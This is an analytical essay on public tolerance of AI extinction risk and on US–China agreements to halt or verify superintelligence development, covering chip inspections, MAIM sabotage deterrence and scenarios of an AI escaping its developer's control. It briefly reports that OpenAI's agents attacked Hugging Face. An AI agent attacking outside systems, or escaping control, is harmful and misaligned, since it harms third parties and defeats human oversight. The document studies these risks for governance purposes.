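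Surveys that ask for a probability usually ask how likely extinction is, and the answers are unstable. Elsey and Moss, of the research group Rethink Priorities, surveyed Americans in 2023 and estimated a median of about 15% and a mean of 26%, though the most common answer was about 1%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard whose median estimate rose from 50% to 70% in one evening. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, so their estimates don't represent the public's.

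The answer format also affects the results. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), respondents estimated the likelihood of extinction in the next decade or two on a slider that started at 0% and moved in 1% steps. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million per year comes to 1 in 10 million over a decade. A respondent who believed the risk was that low could only answer 0% or overstate it by a factor of at least 100,000.

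A survey of acceptable risk would have the same problem. Few people need to distinguish 1 in a million from 1 in 100 million, so their answers would depend heavily on the survey's scale and examples. A better survey might describe each probability as a number of expected deaths, state the benefits, and word the question differently for different groups. If the median ranged from 1% to 1 in a million depending on the wording, we would at least know that most people have no fixed limit.

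### Why some risks seem worse than others

Researchers have studied acceptable risk for other technologies since the 1960s. One of the first was Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who, as *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) explains, thought that risk analysis had to account for public attitudes and values. In a 1969 paper, he tried to infer those attitudes from the death rates society already tolerated. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from activities imposed on them.

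This gives a strict limit for AI. About 1 in 8,500 Americans dies on the roads each year. If we treat driving as voluntary, an imposed risk would have to be 1,000 times lower, or about 1 in 8.5 million per year. This falls between ONR's "broadly acceptable" line and Russell's limit.

But Starr also found that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. A technology ten times as beneficial could then be 1,000 times as dangerous and still be acceptable, which would fully offset the stricter limit on involuntary risks. Starr fitted this rule to a handful of activities, so it isn't reliable for a technology that might end the world. Still, his approach gives a low limit for superintelligence only if people don't expect enormous benefits from it.

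The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues objected that people may put up with a death rate they don't find acceptable, because they don't know the risk or can't reduce it. In 1978 they asked volunteers in Oregon to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and to say how much safer each would have to be before they found it acceptable. The volunteers wanted many of them to be safer.

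Slovic later found that two qualities explain much of how people judge a hazard. One is dread, which is high when a hazard is catastrophic, fatal and out of people's control. The other is unfamiliarity, which is high when a hazard is new and neither the public nor scientists understand it well. Nuclear power scored high on both, and people wanted strict rules for it even though it had killed far fewer people than cars. Superintelligence should score at least as high, and in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

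Surveys fit this theory only partly. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had 1,100 people in Germany rate possible developments in AI on scales from −100% to 100%. AI that humans can no longer control got a high average risk rating, 57%, but AI that supervises people's private lives got 67% and AI misused by criminals got 68%. Americans also worry more about familiar dangers. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

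Experts may be more willing than the public to accept the risk. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compared 1,100 members of the public with 119 AI experts and found that experts gave more weight to AI's benefits while the public gave more weight to its risks. A company that relies on its own staff to judge how much risk is acceptable will probably set a higher limit than its customers would.

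### What Coxon's resignation changed

Coxon announced his resignation in a post on 9 September 2026. Five days later it had 170 million views, according to Smith. Other AI researchers had quit with similar warnings, including Hinton in 2023 and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI in 2024. Smith isn't sure why Coxon's warning spread so much further, but he suggests that people were already uneasy because AI had just solved a famous mathematical problem and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios attributes much of the attention to Hubinger, who publicly backed Coxon while still working at Anthropic.

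Barack Obama soon urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and within days Amodei had published his proposal to slow down. By 20 September, 69% of Americans had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to the Reuters/Ipsos poll.

Opinions seem to have changed much less than attention did. TechRadar's *most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reported months earlier that 71% of Americans thought AI was developing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll two weeks after the resignation, the figure was 64%. The pollsters used different methods, so the drop may mean nothing, but there is no sign of a sharp rise. Reuters/Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could easily be chance.

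People had been uneasy about AI for a long time. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) found that a majority of Americans in May of that year believed AI could threaten civilization. Gallup (2026) had found that attitudes to AI, after improving for two years, cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. Coxon appears to have given people who already disliked the pace of AI a reason to talk about extinction.

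### Strong opinions, low priority

People who think AI is dangerous may not vote on that belief. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from early summer 2026. In it, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues.

People who rank inflation above extinction probably still care about extinction. They may rank inflation higher because they think a politician can do something about it. They may also tell a pollster that extinction is likely without believing it the way they believe their rent is due. Either way, a politician who ignores the danger loses few votes. Campaigners have trouble changing this. In a test with 1,063 respondents, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that messages about existential risk mobilized people least, while messages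 about jobs and children worked best.

The midterm elections on 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress, fit the same pattern. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue, with candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* concludes that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although campaign groups favoring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

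The elections show that supporting AI safety didn't ruin a candidate's chances, and that the industry's spending couldn't reliably determine results. They don't show that voters chose a stricter limit on catastrophic risk. No candidate campaigned on a specific probability of catastrophe, and a candidate who favored safety may have won because it was a good year for Democrats. In the AP-NORC poll, few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI.

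Voters can still slow AI down without thinking about extinction. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that about two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centers. Someone who blocks one because of the noise also makes it harder to train the next model. This is a poor way to manage extinction risk, because it does nothing to make the models safer.

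### Outside the United States

In July and August 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults what might cause human extinction. They named AI far less often than nuclear weapons or climate change. The survey took place two years before Coxon resigned, so the answers may be different now, but they suggest that the British government was under little public pressure to act on the risk of extinction from AI.

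Trust in regulators varies widely between countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The average was 54%, and Singapore's share was 81%. People who trust their regulator may accept a technology that others would reject, so the same risk could be politically acceptable in Singapore but not in the United States.

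Chinese people are among the most optimistic about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, so its Chinese respondents are richer and more urban than the country as a whole, and some may hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. The question also covers products like translation apps, and someone who loves those could still fear superintelligence. There seems to be no good Chinese poll that makes people choose between safety and speed. If the optimism is real, Xi's government faces less public pressure to slow down than an American president does, though it also depends less on public approval.

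### Does using AI mean accepting the risk?

Americans are using AI more, but they are also more worried about it. Fox News found that 48% of voters used it at least monthly in December 2025, up six points in six months, and that 63% were extremely or very worried about it, up seven points in two years. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of October 2026, 57% thought AI was bad for society, but 50% thought it was good for them personally.

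People's use of AI is weak evidence that they accept its risks, though an economist might trust what people do over what they tell a pollster. One person who gives up chatbots loses something useful and reduces the risk of extinction by almost nothing, so it makes sense to use AI and also vote for limits on it, just as drivers vote for speed limits. A halt to training more powerful models also wouldn't take away the ones people already have.

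Using AI raises risk in another way, because customers' money pays for the next model. It may also change users' opinions. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 39% of daily AI users supported unrestricted development, one of the highest shares of any group. But enthusiasts are more likely to use AI, so we can't tell how much of this support comes from using it.

The American public favors less risk but puts only weak pressure on politicians to reduce it. No more than 31% of people picked the faster option in any of the choices above, even when the question mentioned China, so a politician who accepts a high risk can't honestly claim that voters demanded it. But AI is so low on most voters' lists of priorities that the politician could probably accept that risk without losing their seat.

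This could change if a delay began to deprive people of a benefit they could see. If an AI company announced that its next model would probably cure Alzheimer's disease, and a regulator delayed its release because of a 1% risk of catastrophe, millions of families would have a strong reason to want it released. No pollster has asked people about a choice like that.

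## Could rivals agree to a stricter standard?

A country that insists on a very low risk falls behind only if its rivals are less strict. If the United States and China both adopted that standard, neither would fall behind by waiting, and competition would no longer be a reason to accept more risk. People would still die in the meantime of diseases that superintelligence might have cured, so an agreement wouldn't answer Bostrom's objection to delay. The agreement would also have to work even though each government expects the other to cheat.

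### Three kinds of agreement

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "off switch" for AI before any of them agrees to stop development. The switch would consist of the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to shut down dangerous projects anywhere in the world. Building it wouldn't commit governments to using it, so those that disagree about the size of the risk could still build it together. If they did use it, they would first deal with any emergency, such as an AI system that had escaped from its developer. They would then pause dangerous development for months or years and use that time to set up a moratorium that could last for decades. The United States might pause alone at first if its lead gave it enough time to negotiate.

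*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also from MIRI, proposes detailed rules for the halt. The agreement would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. People could still use existing models and build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that could change the limits.

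Toby Ord wants a moratorium on superintelligence. In a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, he distinguished this from a pause, which implies that development will resume automatically. A moratorium stays in place until society decides there is a compelling case for lifting it, so the burden of proof falls on the people who want to build superintelligence. Ord thinks nobody has yet shown that it would be safe, or that anyone has the legitimacy to create it.

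The AI Futures Project's Plan A, by contrast, has a restart date. As Gan (2026) summarizes it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, stop AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035, and resume it in 2040.

Without a treaty, one side can promise to slow down as long as the others do, and return to full speed if they don't. After the Hugging Face incident, Fortune (2026) reported that AI companies wanted something similar among themselves, with neutral, government-backed rules that would bind every company at once and provide a way to verify a slowdown. Amodei would eventually like to coordinate with authoritarian states too. A conditional promise is easy to make, because the side making it loses nothing if the others refuse. But it limits speed, not risk, so two countries could both keep their word and reach superintelligence at the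 same time, with a 20% chance that it kills everyone.

| Design | Who checks | What ends the limit | How safe superintelligence has to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | A technical body, plus each country's own intelligence services | Possibly a consensus that alignment methods work, after years of success, and a jointly monitored project | "Justified confidence" that there is no catastrophic risk |
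| Ord's moratorium | Left open; he suggests inspections, chips that report their location, or matched cuts | A decision that the case for lifting it is compelling | Safe and legitimate, with no figure given |
| Conditional promise | Outside evaluators or governments | Another country speeding up | No requirement |

None of the three designs sets a maximum probability of catastrophe, but governments can agree to an initial halt without one. A government that would accept a 1% risk and one that would accept 1 in a million can both sign a halt while they think the risk is 10%. They would disagree only later, when safety research had brought the risk below 1% and the first government wanted to start building.

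Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews past weapons and environmental treaties and finds that none specified the conditions that would end the whole treaty. He suggests a fixed period during which a new organization works out when development can safely resume. Members could also withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so members could leave in time if a country outside the agreement started building one.

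Governments could instead ask a council of experts to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years. This would come closest to a shared limit on absolute risk. Finke expects governments to dislike the idea, because they might weigh the dangers differently from the council and wouldn't want its estimate to bind them.

### What inspectors would have to find

A country could cheat by doing forbidden training at a data center known to inspectors, or by using chips they don't know about. Most verification plans therefore start with the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that tracking chips is more reliable than searching for secret data centers. Searching is getting harder because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Outsiders can monitor the supply of advanced chips because few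 companies make them.

Inspectors would visit each declared data center, count its chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Under MIRI's agreement, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, about $500,000 worth, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing, since the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips could eventually report this, but they aren't ready, so at first inspectors would need continuing physical access.

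Finding undeclared sites is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends records from companies that supply data center equipment, satellite and infrared images, and inspections of suspicious places. Inspectors could also check building designs for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Even with all these methods, inspectors would have difficulty finding an underwater data center or any other that was carefully hidden.

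Even a small gap in the count of chips could matter. The Institute for Progress's forecast implies that China will have about 6 million H100-equivalents of its own at the end of 2027. If inspectors accounted for 99% of them, 60,000 would still be missing. If each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at half that speed, the missing chips could finish a training run at MIRI's upper limit in about nine hours, and one a thousand times larger in 13 months. They would draw roughly 100 megawatts or more in one place, which should show up on infrared images, but they would be much harder to notice if spread over 50 sites. Inspectors would therefore need either an almost complete count or a good chance of catching a secret project within its first year.

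Ord suggests that the two countries could also destroy equal amounts of computing power. Each could watch the other do it, and they would not first have to agree on how many chips exist.

The terms would be difficult to negotiate, though. Suppose the United States has 160 units of computing power and China has 10, which is about the present ratio. If each destroys nine units, the American advantage grows from 16 to 1 to 151 to 1. If each destroys 90%, the ratio stays the same, but the United States gives up 144 units and China gives up nine. A hidden reserve also matters more as the cuts get deeper. If China secretly kept two extra units after a 90% cut, it would have three instead of one, and the real ratio would be about 5 to 1.

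### Better algorithms and more chips

A limit on training runs gets weaker every year because developers find more efficient methods. MIRI's researchers cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. Today, 16 H100s running at half speed would take about four years to do 10²⁴ operations. After four years of progress at that rate, the same capability would require 1/81 as many operations, which the same chips could do in less than three weeks.

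MIRI's agreement would therefore also forbid research that leads toward superintelligence. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. This is the least convincing part of the plan, because governments can't detect an idea for a better algorithm by the space or electricity it uses. In 2025 MIRI's researchers thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They warned that once AI could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. AI already does part of this research, so a halt that began now might have to be more intrusive than the one MIRI designed.

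Both countries also keep adding chips during a pause, so a follower that starts cheating later can catch up faster. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it started cheating on the first day, but only 5.7 months if it started after two years. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. After 18.9 months in Gan's main example, that monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating, and the agreement is no longer worth keeping.

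The agreement would last longer, 25.5 months, if the countries also did verified safety research in parallel, and 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much. If monitoring cost twice as much, they would have no reason to cooperate. Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months. Gan's inputs are assumptions, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they show that a long pause probably has to restrict the supply of chips as well as their use. Gan also finds that if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement that let China catch up in chips would therefore be harder to enforce.

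Ord accepts that computing power might accumulate under a moratorium, and that many companies might wait just below the limit, ready to race when it ended. He suggests extending the restrictions to the handful of companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. He also thinks a long moratorium could get easier to maintain, because investors would stop funding a technology that nobody is allowed to build, and because people might come to see building it as wrong. A century ago, many intellectuals assumed that people would breed genetically superior humans once they could, yet hardly anyone now tries, even without inspectors in every laboratory. But a country that lagged behind in genetics had no reason to fear for its survival, so the comparison probably makes relying on moral disapproval look easier than it is.

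### Threatening sabotage instead

Two rivals might also restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, describe an arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each country threatens to sabotage any project that might give the other a decisive advantage. Barnett and Scher analyze a similar scenario, in which each government spies on the other's AI projects and disrupts any that get too close to superintelligence. If both governments expect this, neither has much to gain by trying to build superintelligence, and AI development stays slow even if nobody carries out the threat.

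This approach is attractive because it requires so little cooperation. The governments only have to fear each other's success. They don't have to trust each other, admit inspectors or even believe that AI could escape human control.

The threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing. Barnett and Scher point out that AI companies would therefore have to protect their models well enough to keep out terrorists, but badly enough that a rival government could watch them and interfere. The better security that Anthropic and others want would weaken the threat.

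Sabotage also has to come in time. Suppose a rival needs three months to discover that a project is close to superintelligence and another two to disable it. The threat is credible if the project needs eight months to gain a decisive advantage, but if recursive self-improvement cuts that to four, the sabotage comes a month too late. Large data centers full of advanced chips are fairly easy to watch and attack today, but more efficient algorithms would make projects smaller and faster.

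The other danger is war. A government that loses a data center worth tens of billions of dollars may retaliate, and a government with bad intelligence may attack a project that was no threat. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high and the risk of losing control of AI as medium. They rate both risks as low under their own plan. They favor that plan, so the ratings aren't neutral, but the concern about war is hard to dismiss.

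Deterrence also sets a limit based on the balance of power rather than on how dangerous AI is. A government would attack when it feared losing its position, which could happen before or after AI became likely to escape control. Two countries that advanced at the same speed might never give each other a reason for sabotage, however dangerous their systems became.

Reassuring rivals could make them less tempted to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that its AI would not threaten their existence, and suggests that commitments to that effect might be stronger within an agreement among several countries. Barnett and Scher think the monitoring needed to make sabotage threats reliable might closely resemble their off switch. Deterrence may therefore work better to enforce an agreement than to replace one.

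### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have agreed on some principles and on ways to talk to each other. In November 2024, as The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* recalls, they agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, President Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to Wong (2026), in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?*

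The United States and China went a little further during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements of a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two sides also planned to share their methods for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. But slowing down was not on the agenda. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same.

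The latest understanding came when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, which would cover much more than nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but named no specific limits on military systems. At the regional summit in Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The new dialogue was also due to meet in November, but it's unclear whether it has.

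A country could honor all of these commitments while building superintelligence as fast as possible. None of them limits training, computing power or research, and none includes inspections. The incident channel helps one government warn the other after something has gone wrong, which could be valuable if an AI system escaped, but it doesn't reduce the chance of an escape. A shared risk limit would require the two governments to agree on which catastrophe they meant, how to estimate its probability, what probability was too high and how to check compliance. At most, they have begun to work on how to estimate the probability, by planning to compare testing methods. Wong proposes that they next draw up a joint list of warning signs in AI models. This seems achievable, because they could agree that a test result was alarming without agreeing on how much risk it implied.

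Weak agreements sometimes become strong ones quickly. In the Korea Times article, Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for diplomacy on AI safety, gives the example of the ozone layer. A 1985 convention established common definitions and a forum for comparing data, but no binding limits on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Seven weeks later, scientists reported a hole in it, and within about two years governments had agreed on binding rules. Ord similarly expects the United States and China to take superintelligence more seriously as its dangers become visible, provided progress is gradual. But this depends on getting a warning that people survive, as they did with the ozone hole.

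### What the bomber cuts suggest

Ord's favorite example of creative verification comes from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted fewer nuclear bombers, but each needed proof that the other's were gone. As Ord tells it, the solution was to saw the planes in half in the open and drag the halves apart, so that the other side could see the result from above.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 limited the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, to 6,000 nuclear warheads each, by the treaty's counting rules, and 1,600 missiles and bombers to carry them. The two sides monitored compliance with base inspections and satellites, and both met the limits by the December 2001 deadline. Some disputes about compliance were still unresolved when the treaty expired in 2009. Two rivals with thousands of warheads aimed at each other thus verified large cuts well enough,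 though not perfectly.

Imperfect verification was good enough for the bomber cuts partly because minor cheating would have gained a country little. A country that hid ten bombers still couldn't have disarmed an opponent with thousands of warheads. Verifying a halt in AI is harder because a single hidden superintelligence project might be decisive if it succeeded. It also gets harder the longer the halt lasts, because better software makes the same AI hardware three times as effective every year.

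The treaty is a more encouraging precedent for what to negotiate. Because warheads can be counted, the two governments could limit them without ever agreeing on an acceptable probability of nuclear war. A realistic agreement on AI would probably also limit things that inspectors can count, such as chips and large training runs. It could greatly reduce the risk without either government saying how much risk it would accept.
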